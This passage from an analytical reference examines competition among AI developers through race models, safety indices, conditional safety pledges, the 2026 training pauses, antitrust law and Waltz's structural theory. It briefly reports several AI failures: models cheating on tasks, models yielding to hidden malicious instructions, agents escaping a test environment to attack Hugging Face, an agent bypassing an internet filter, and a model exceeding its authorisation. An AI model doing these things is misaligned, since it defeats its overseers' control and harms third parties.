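Specialisation also protects a developer only while rivals' products can't do the same work. A system that could do any mental work could serve programmers, banks and hospitals alike, so the first developer to build one could take customers from companies it doesn't compete with today. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A developer with loyal customers may therefore race almost as hard as one without them.

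### Safety as a selling point

Competition would do less harm if customers preferred careful developers. Anthropic justifies building powerful AI partly by the hope of such a *race to the top*, as people in the industry call it. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) describes the company's safety mission as requiring it to be at the frontier, because otherwise developers that care less about safety would set the frontier. A careful developer with a leading model can publish its safety practices and hire the best safety researchers, and rivals then have to match it or lose customers and staff.

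The payoff table at the start of this reference shows how strongly customers would have to prefer careful developers. There, a developer that went fast alone took 30 points of the market from a careful rival. Suppose that buyers who value care return *x* of those points. Against a careful rival, a developer gets 60 − *x* from speed and 50 from care. Against a fast rival, it gets 10 from speed and *x* from care. Care is the best response in both cases if *x* is more than 10. Buyers therefore have to return just over a third of the lost business, because the developer's own fear of a catastrophe already gives it a reason to be careful.

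This calculation leaves out a drawback of Anthropic's strategy. A careful company has to be close to its rivals in capability to influence them, but in the basic race model, a close rival makes the leader cut its precautions. The strategy makes the industry safer only if the benefit of the company's example outweighs the harm from the added competition.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out when a market rewards safety. A company must know how safe its product is, and buyers must be able to find out, either before release or from failures afterwards. Buyers must also care enough to refuse unsafe products or pay less for them, and the company must expect to need their goodwill for a long time.

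AI developers meet these conditions poorly. Buyers can't inspect a neural network for danger, and waiting for failures is a bad method if the first serious one could be irreversible. Developers may also be overconfident about their own models. Askell and colleagues add that if progress came in one sudden leap, the winner could gain such a large advantage that customers' opinions would hardly matter to it. Drug companies also gain from being early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make those companies bear more of the cost of failures.

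Developers also share part of their reputation. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier model could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. A careless company's accident would hurt careful companies too, so they gain less from a better safety record. This shared risk also gives them a reason to want stricter rules for everyone.

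### Users who judge the regulator

Users who can't assess an AI system may still be able to assess whoever checks it. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model users, developers and regulators. Members of each group copy those who are doing better. A developer can pay extra to make its system safe. A regulator can pay for effective enforcement, which penalises unsafe developers, but it receives funding only when users adopt AI.

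If users can't tell a good regulator from a bad one, every regulator does better by saving the cost of enforcement. Even an enormous penalty then has no effect, because nobody imposes it.

The outcome can change if users adopt AI only under a regulator with a good reputation. Let *x* be the share of users who behave this way, and suppose all developers comply with the rules. A regulator then gains from enforcing the rules if *x* times its funding exceeds the cost of enforcing them. If that cost is a quarter of the funding, for example, *x* must be above a quarter. A developer gains from complying if the penalty, multiplied by *x* and by the share of regulators that enforce the rules, exceeds the cost of making its system safe. If the penalty is three times that cost and every regulator enforces the rules, *x* must be above a third.

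In this version of the model, all the other users never use AI, so it doesn't show how many people could use AI without checking before regulators stopped making an effort. Discerning users also reward the regulator, whose penalties keep developers acting safely, whereas the race-to-the-top argument requires users to reward safe developers directly.

### Who gets paid for safety

Even if customers value safety, the developer may not receive the full benefit of providing it. Tsoy models one AI developer that supplies competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives a traveller bad legal advice costs the agency money, so the agency will pay for a safer model. But the agencies bargain with the developer over the price and keep part of the gain from its safety work.

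Suppose bargaining power is equal, the agencies pay by subscription, and 100 examples of the developer's safety data are worth only 10 of an agency's own, with other amounts following the same square-root rule. Under the model's formula, the developer then collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit, as long as the agencies also do some safety training.

The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise that total, because each hopes to take customers from the others. But fiercer competition doesn't always increase their spending. With two agencies, the formula implies that a given saving from safety is worth 16% less to each when γ is 2/3 than when their products are unrelated, because competition also shrinks the business the saving applies to. Tsoy's results concern everyday errors, not catastrophes, and the model has only one AI developer.

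### How far developers differ

Independent comparisons could give buyers some of the information they lack. One of the broadest is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. The institute hopes that comparing safety practices will put reputational pressure on companies. A panel of seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a company survey up to 3 June 2026. The top grade, A+, is worth 4.3 points.

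| Developer | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
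| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F |

A race to the top should raise the grades of the lowest-scoring developers. Of the eight developers graded both times, only Meta got a higher grade over this half-year, and four got lower ones. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may explain some of the decline. The index also rewards disclosure, so a company that does careful work in private will score badly. Four of the nine developers didn't answer the survey.

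Tests of the models themselves also find large differences. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, while an attacker could get such help from xAI's Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

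The start-up Gray Swan launched a wider set of tests in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8% of tasks that gave it a chance to score well without doing the work. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated on 4.1%, Grok 4.7 on 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 62.8%. But two larger Google models did best when attackers hid malicious instructions in the material a model was reading, so which developer a buyer would consider safest depends on the test.

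Cheating and hidden instructions hurt customers directly, so developers should lose business over these failures. The wide range suggests that this hasn't yet happened reliably, perhaps because most public safety data has come from the developers themselves.

There is little direct evidence that buyers pay more for safety. Anthropic has a higher safety score than OpenAI but charges the same price per input token for an equally capable top model, though the score may have brought it more customers at that price. Anthropic also receives a large share of business spending, but those customers may have just wanted a good coding model. Some buyers object to limits on use, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

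A reputation for safety may matter more to employees. The website The State of AI describes Anthropic's warnings about existential risk as useful product differentiation. It says they attracted a researcher named Coxon, who joined in 2026. He later said the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead.

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that its legal structure, which requires it to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' interests, is consistent with its commitment to safety. But Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down in the same document how much it would sacrifice for safety.

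### The least careful developer

If precautions take time, the developer that takes the fewest has an advantage in speed. The first company to build a dangerous system may then be less careful than the typical company in the industry, which is an example of a *selection effect*.

Suppose three developers have equal resources. Two are careful, and each would cause a catastrophe with probability 10% if it arrived first. The third skips most of its testing, works twice as fast, and would cause one with probability 50%. If the chance of arriving first is proportional to speed, the careless developer wins half the time. The chance that the winner causes a catastrophe is then 30%, compared with 23% if each developer were equally likely to win.

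Today's industry doesn't show this pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI score highest on the safety index and also lead on capability, while Mistral is last on safety and far behind the frontier. This is weak evidence against the selection effect, because these companies' resources are very unequal and a rich developer can afford both speed and safety. Careful developers may also keep their lead by becoming less careful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found the four highest-ranked companies had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

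### Many separate judgements

Even an industry of equally careful developers would have a problem if each decided alone what was safe to release. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic admits its releases depend on judgement calls and that it can't guarantee it will recognise every capability it should restrict.

Suppose n developers each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its own model safe and releasing it. If the judgements are independent, the chance that at least one developer releases is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten, even though each developer is equally careful in both cases. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*, because when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

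In practice, judgements are partly correlated, because developers use similar tests and hire the same outside evaluators. If all developers shared one judgement, the chance of a dangerous release would be 10% regardless of how many developers there were. If they shared one judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, the chance would be 19% with three developers and 38% with ten.

However, correlation also makes it more likely that every developer misses the same danger. Three independent developers would all miss it only once in a thousand cases, so at least one would nearly always be able to warn the others, whereas three developers with a single shared judgement would all miss it one time in ten. Commercial pressure can also push every developer's judgement in the same direction. If it raised each developer's error rate from 10% to 20%, the chance of a dangerous release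 by at least one of three independent developers would rise from 27% to 49%.

Independent judgements are valuable if developers combine them. A majority vote among the three would approve a dangerous release only 2.8% of the time. Even without a vote, a developer can learn from what its rivals do. Suppose a type of model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and developers judge either kind correctly 90% of the time. If two of them judge it dangerous and the third judges it safe, there is a 90% chance that the third is wrong. In practice, the third developer would need to know that its rivals held back for safety reasons and not because the model was unprofitable.

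When developers differ in caution, the overall risk depends most on the least careful one. If two developers each have an error rate of 2% and a third has an error rate of 50%, the chance of at least one dangerous release is 52%. Making the first two perfect lowers that chance only to 50%, while reducing the third's error rate to 10% lowers it to 14%. In this example, a minimum standard for everyone would achieve more than further improvement by the leaders. FAR.AI has proposed such a standard for safeguards against misuse, using only defences that some developers already run.

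### Weights that nobody can recall

Open-weight developers give away the kind of models that closed developers sell, and some earn money elsewhere, as NVIDIA does from chips and Alibaba from cloud computing. Their models affect closed rivals' caution in two opposing ways. A free model that catches up within months reduces the profit from a lead, so closed developers have less to gain by racing for one, though the race doesn't end, as it would in Gan's model if all research were published. But such a model also shortens how long a closed developer can usefully withhold a dangerous capability.

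Giving a model away can also weaken the developer's reason to make it safe. In Tsoy's mathematical model, the developer invests in safety only because customers will pay more for a safer product. Tsoy leaves open-weight models to later work, but setting the developer's share of the gain to zero in the formula gives no safety training beyond the baseline. An open-weight developer would need another reward, such as a better reputation or more sales of its other products.

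Closed and open-weight developers differ most in what they can do after a mistake. A closed developer that discovers a dangerous ability can block requests or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can only publish a new version and hope people stop using the old one. Suppose a model creates a 1% chance of a disaster in each month it is available. The total chance is about 2% if the developer withdraws the model after two months, and about 45% if it stays available for five years. The second figure is probably too high for most dangers, because defences improve over time. A closed developer also can't withdraw copies of a model if someone steals its files.

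The added danger depends on what other developers would have done. If a rival was going to publish an equally dangerous model six months later, publishing first adds only six months of exposure, or about 6% in the same example. But every open-weight developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all do, such a model comes out earlier than any of them would have chosen for the industry as a whole.

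Gray Swan's tests generally found open-weight models easier to manipulate than closed ones. According to iAfrica, one of NVIDIA's open-weight models failed 94.3% of the tests with hidden instructions, compared with 2.3% for the best closed model. Openness alone doesn't explain such differences, since closed models from xAI and Google were among the most likely to cheat. The Future of Life Institute grades developers partly on whether they protect their safeguards from later retraining, which is much harder for a model that anyone can download. Part of an open-weight developer's low grade may therefore reflect its decision to publish its models rather than carelessness in its other work.

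## When one developer holds back: pledges, pauses and common rules

If a developer slows down to work on safety, its own models become less dangerous, but the overall danger also depends on how its rivals react. In economic models, rivals can either slow down too, because they have less reason to fear being overtaken, or speed up to win the business the developer gives up.

### How rivals respond in theory

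According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a company convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well, which can leave every company better off. The paper claims this benefit only for some environments.

The earlier invented example, in which developers share a pool of resources, shows how this can work. With two developers, each spends 22% of its resources on speed, and the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives is also 22%. Suppose one developer commits to spending only 19%. The other is then less likely to be beaten, and being beaten is less likely to end in a catastrophe, so it has less reason to hurry and cuts its own share to a little over 21%. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 20%. Both developers can expect to gain, but the rival gains about nine times as much as the one that made the commitment.

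The commitment has to be binding, because once the rival has slowed down, the first developer would do best to return to about 22%. A rival that expected this would not slow down.

Even a binding commitment can leave a developer worse off if it is too strict. The best common rule for the two developers would limit each one's spending to 11%. If one developer adopts that limit alone, its rival still spends 20%, and the developer's expected payoff is about a fifth lower than if it had raced. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 17%, a drop about half as large as under the common rule.

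*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is less hopeful about rivals. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint makes everyone safer by the same proportion whatever the others do, so it affects their choices only through the commercial prize. For a rival whose chance of winning the prize is *p*, arriving a month earlier raises the value of what it stands to gain by this fraction, apart from discounting:

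κΠ*p*(1 − *p*)/(*B* + Π*p*)

As before, *B* is the value of a developer's business, Π is the prize and κ is the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates. If three developers are level and one drops back, each of the other two has a better than one-in-three chance of the prize. This raises the numerator, because a head start shifts a developer's chances most when they are close to one in two. It also raises the denominator, because each rival now has more to lose in a catastrophe. The rivals speed up if the prize is small, because the numerator then rises more than the denominator, and slow down if the prize is large, because the denominator then rises more.

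When *N* developers start level, a rival slows down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*. This threshold is zero for two developers, so a rival always slows down. It is three times *B* for three developers and eight times *B* for four. For the same prize, rivals are therefore more likely to speed up when there are more developers.

Gan's main scenario has three developers and a prize of three times *B*, exactly on the dividing line. A small amount of restraint by one developer then has no effect on the others, while a large amount makes them slow down partially. Without any restraint, all three put 50% of their computing power into research, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. Gan calculates what happens if one developer limits itself:

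| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had the same limit | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, one developer almost completely halts its research, and most of the benefit comes directly from that halt. By Gan's formulas, the chance of a catastrophe would have been 61% if the rivals had stayed at 50%, so their response accounts for only four points of the 18-point drop. The restrained developer finishes the takeoff period about four years after its rivals, which cuts its chance of the prize from 33% to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though a catastrophe is less likely, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles.

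A much milder common rule does better than this. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the best version would set every developer's research share at 7.7% and lower the chance of a catastrophe to 47%.

Developers would still have a reason to break a voluntary agreement. Suppose all three agreed to the 0.06% limit and one secretly returned to 50%. If the others didn't react, it would finish more than four years early and have a 96% chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff would rise by about 40%, although the chance of a catastrophe would go from 6% to 40%. Gan concludes that a pledge alone would not keep developers to the common limit.

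The two papers probably differ partly because of what a developer does with the resources it takes away from speed. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it spends them on safety, so its rivals have less to fear if it wins. In Gan's model, the share of computing power that goes to safety is fixed, and a developer that cuts research uses the freed computing power to serve customers. Gan's prize also goes to somebody however slowly the industry moves, so a developer that slows down leaves more of it for the others to compete for. Neither result is an estimate for real companies. Gan's developers choose a single research share for the whole takeoff, so they cannot reward each other's restraint as firms do in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where pacing can be an equilibrium.

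### Promises that depend on rivals

Some leaders of AI companies say they would slow down if everyone else did. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

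Anthropic's safety policy originally committed the company, regardless of what its rivals did, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with commitments that depend on what competitors do.

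The policy cites a collective action problem as justification. If one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another justification. Under the old policy, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so could trigger expensive precautions or a pause.

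Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines roughly as models that could double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
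- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Under the policy, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the burden would be no greater than it was for the competitor, but not necessarily to delay.

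Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. These commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, although the basic race model predicts the least caution in close races. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

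Anthropic's commitment to delay while ahead is also weaker than the binding commitment in the theory. It ends if a rival catches up, so it gives rivals little reason to slow down. But it covers a case in which a company might otherwise race, like the leader with a very wide lead in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

The second commitment rewards caution, but it applies only once every relevant competitor is careful. That becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. If each rival independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, two rivals would both meet it 64% of the time, and four rivals would all meet it only 41% of the time.

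When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The clause depends on a rival's release rather than on how far behind the rival is. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

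The third condition relies on the argument that a model adds less danger if an equally dangerous one is already available, which is similar to an argument open-weight developers can make about each other. This could be true of a single release. But if every developer had such a clause, one careless company could lower the standard for all the others, which would only have to stay somewhat safer than that company. The requirement to acknowledge any change publicly at least lets outsiders dispute the reasoning. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

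### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably played a role.

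OpenAI then slowed its wider development and paused work on Astra, its next model. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Astra began to reach selected organisations on 3 September.

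Anthropic announced a narrower pause on 31 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it wrote that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning.

OpenAI soon paused again. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. In *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), the Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would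 resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Google and Anthropic released new leading models before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

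These dates can't show whether OpenAI's restraint made its rivals slow down or speed up. Companies plan releases months ahead, and nobody outside Google or Anthropic knows what they would have done if OpenAI had carried on. The first pause was also short. Even if it had stopped all of OpenAI's progress for two weeks, OpenAI would have lost only about half a point on Epoch AI's index, based on the industry's usual pace.

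The episodes do show that a company will give up some speed after losing control of its own systems, even when it has close rivals. This is further evidence against reading the basic race model literally. The episodes are weaker evidence about whether a company would hold back before anything has gone wrong, when it has only a forecast of danger to act on.

### Pledges without a speed limit

In July 2026, before the first of these pauses, leading AI companies signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

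On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress until safety research could catch up. Holland & Knight explain that he wasn't asking for a moratorium. The first step he proposed was for companies to give independent evaluators such as METR lasting access to their systems and training, similar to what employees have. The second was for companies to coordinate on the pace of development, and the third was international cooperation.

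Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk also endorsed the essay.

The companies thus matched each other on oversight, which doesn't by itself slow anyone down. It may still make a later agreement on speed easier to keep, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests, provided the evaluators' contracts let them report secret progress.

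The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check that they work, to appoint an independent outside auditor, and to have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Gan points out that it also does not address how fast the companies develop AI.

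In Gan's model the accord therefore leaves the race unchanged, because a developer gains as much from an extra month's lead as before. Audits can still reduce the danger if they lead companies to do more safety work. If they raised the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, slightly lower than when one developer almost halts its research. But because research would be less dangerous, developers would also raise its share from 50% to 75%, leaving no computing power for customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 4%.

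Gan doesn't model the audits, and so may understate their effect on speed. An auditor that found a serious fault could delay a release, and so could a board committee that feared the legal consequences of ignoring it. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so outsiders may never learn that a company overrode a warning. Writing the four layers of control into law, which the accord mentions as a possibility, would make them binding but still leave each company free to choose its speed.

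### Competition law and joint pacing

A company can slow down on its own without breaking competition law, but agreeing with rivals to slow down together may violate the Sherman Act, the main American statute against agreements that restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such a pact as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. In Gan's model, slowing down together has the most effect and slowing down alone has the least, so the legal risk falls on the more effective option.

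American courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees this more lenient treatment to qualifying research ventures and to organisations that set standards. Holland & Knight find that it would protect a pacing agreement only partially. Congress wrote the act for companies that want to do research together, and a pacing agreement would have them all do less research.

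Within days of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI services filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (called xAI in the accord), according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They argue that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable. Tom's Hardware reports that they accept that AI development needs to slow for safety but object to companies arranging it privately among themselves.

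Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver. Altman had replied that OpenAI could start giving the public more confidence in its safety without waiting for one. To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies reached an agreement. Companies that only watch each other and make similar choices don't break the law, and endorsing an essay is not obviously a promise to slow down.

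Even so, the lawsuit points to a legal risk in conditional promises. In theory, developers cooperate by making clear that they will slow down if others do and speed up if others cheat. A plaintiff could use the same statements as evidence of an agreement, and stating the conditions more clearly may help the plaintiff as well as the company's rivals.

Officials have shown little interest in granting an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, however, describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety measures. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant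 that the largest companies could use both to keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

This suspicion has some basis in the economics. If every developer slows down equally, they finish in the same order, so the leaders stay ahead. By Gan's formulas, the strict common rule would also more than triple each developer's expected payoff. All of that gain comes from a lower chance of catastrophe, which would benefit the public too. But the model leaves out prices, so it can't show whether a pact would also let the companies charge more. Gan suggests that the law should distinguish safety standards and limits on research speed from agreements on price or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

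Other kinds of cooperation carry less legal risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law allows some cooperation on safety and has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. The department can also review a proposed arrangement and tell the companies whether it expects to challenge it.

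In 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a policy statement on sharing technical information about cyber threats. AI developers could cooperate on similar terms, for example by warning each other about a way of getting round safeguards without discussing prices or plans. But the statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a common rule would have to govern. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needs special legal protection.

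A limit set by law would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies can obey a law without agreeing with one another. It could also bind developers that would never join a voluntary pact. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, possibly through national regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may support such rules out of self-interest, since common limits remove the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

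## What structural theories of international politics predict for AI developers

A limit set by law needs an authority that can enforce it. States have no such authority above them, a condition that political scientists call *anarchy*. The most influential account of how states compete under it is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which tries to explain why states with very different governments so often act alike. Waltz's answer is that they all act within the same structure, which has three parts:

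- The *ordering principle* is whether anyone is in charge. Inside a country, the government outranks everyone else. Among states, nobody has a right to command, so each has to look after itself.
- The *differentiation of units* is the division of labour. Courts, ministries and armies do different jobs within a state, but states all do much the same jobs as one another. Waltz therefore drops this part when he turns to international politics.
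- The *distribution of capabilities* is how power divides among states, and above all how many great powers there are. This part changes over time, so it can explain why one period differs from another.

Waltz took much of this from economics. He compared international politics to a market, which forms without anyone planning it and then limits what each firm can do, so applying the theory to companies partly returns it to its source. No industry body can order an AI developer to slow down, each developer does its own training and testing, and capability scores give a rough distribution of power. Differences in customers or openness are not part of structure for Waltz, because his "differentiation" concerns functions, not products. The most obvious weakness of the comparison is that companies have governments above them.

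Most work that applies these ideas to AI is about states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from the lack of a central authority and expects states to protect their relative power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the American government could reassure its rivals. It answers the objection that companies are the main developers by arguing that government and companies may become more closely linked. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between superpowers and one among a handful of companies.

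No published work seems to apply the whole theory to developers' safety practice. Alex Ray's short forum post on one part of it, the security dilemma, comes closest. The other applications below are original hypotheses. Each matters only if it predicts something that a *single-level* race model does not. Such a model has one kind of competitor, with no authority above it or rivalry below it.

### Do competitors grow alike?

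Waltz argued that competition makes competitors similar. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other continental powers and Japan copied its military staff system, because a state that kept worse methods risked defeat. States also learn to behave as others expect. Waltz's example is the early Soviet government, which at first scorned diplomacy but within a few years was sending well-mannered delegates to conferences.

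If developers behave in the same way, practices that seem to help a leading company should spread to its rivals, whatever their founders think about the dangers of AI, and practices that seem to hold a leader back should disappear everywhere. The basic race model predicts neither, because its teams don't learn methods from each other. Each team's safety level depends on its position and its enmity towards its rivals.

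The best test is the spread of *safety frameworks*, documents in which a developer lists dangerous capabilities, explains how it will test for them and says what precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, though no law required them to. The three documents had different names but shared a basic plan of taking stronger precautions as models reached higher levels of capability.

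The next wave of frameworks is weaker evidence, because a company that publishes one at a government's request is responding to authority, and under anarchy there is no such authority. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the following summit, in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so around the deadline, and xAI published a draft. A California law then made frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers from January 2026.

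The two causes are hard to separate, because governments took the idea of frameworks from the companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that leading firms could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt or constrain regulation. The frameworks are a mild example, since a few companies chose the format and the law then required their rivals to produce something similar.

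Similar documents haven't led to similar conduct. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) made the promise in Seoul but failed the risk-assessment part of the Future of Life Institute's index, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta shared the best grade. This could mean imitation works mainly among companies that compete closely for the same customers and staff. But those four are also large, American and under heavy public scrutiny, so they may have reached the same grade independently.

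Developers should also imitate each other in loosening safety promises, and they did loosen them one after another. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its clause about careless rivals two months later, and Anthropic tied its main commitments to competitors in February 2026.

A race model explains this just as easily, since all these companies faced the same pressure. The wording slightly favours the race model, because companies that were copying each other would probably have written more similar conditions. OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival releases, while Anthropic's commitments depend on who is ahead and how well rivals can defend the safety of their models.

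A clearer case of imitation came in September 2026, when OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators lasting access within days of Anthropic making the same commitment. In the basic race model, a developer has no reason to copy a rival's oversight. But refusing would have made OpenAI look worse than Anthropic, which a company that cares how it looks to officials, customers and employees would want to avoid.

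### Combining against the strongest

Waltz expected weaker states to join forces against the strongest state, because it is the one that threatens them. He called this *balancing*, as opposed to *bandwagoning*, which means joining the likely winner. He illustrated the difference with the contest to lead a political party. Rivals unite against the front-runner until someone looks certain to win, then hurry to join the winner, because a losing candidate can still get a good job. States balance instead because losing could end their independence.

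Translated to AI, trailing developers should share models, standards or computing power in order to limit the leader, and should change partners when the lead changes. The basic race model has nothing to say about who will ally with whom, so this is a new prediction. The model does show what an alliance would do to the danger. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, enmity is at its maximum of 1, and allies can simply add their capabilities together:

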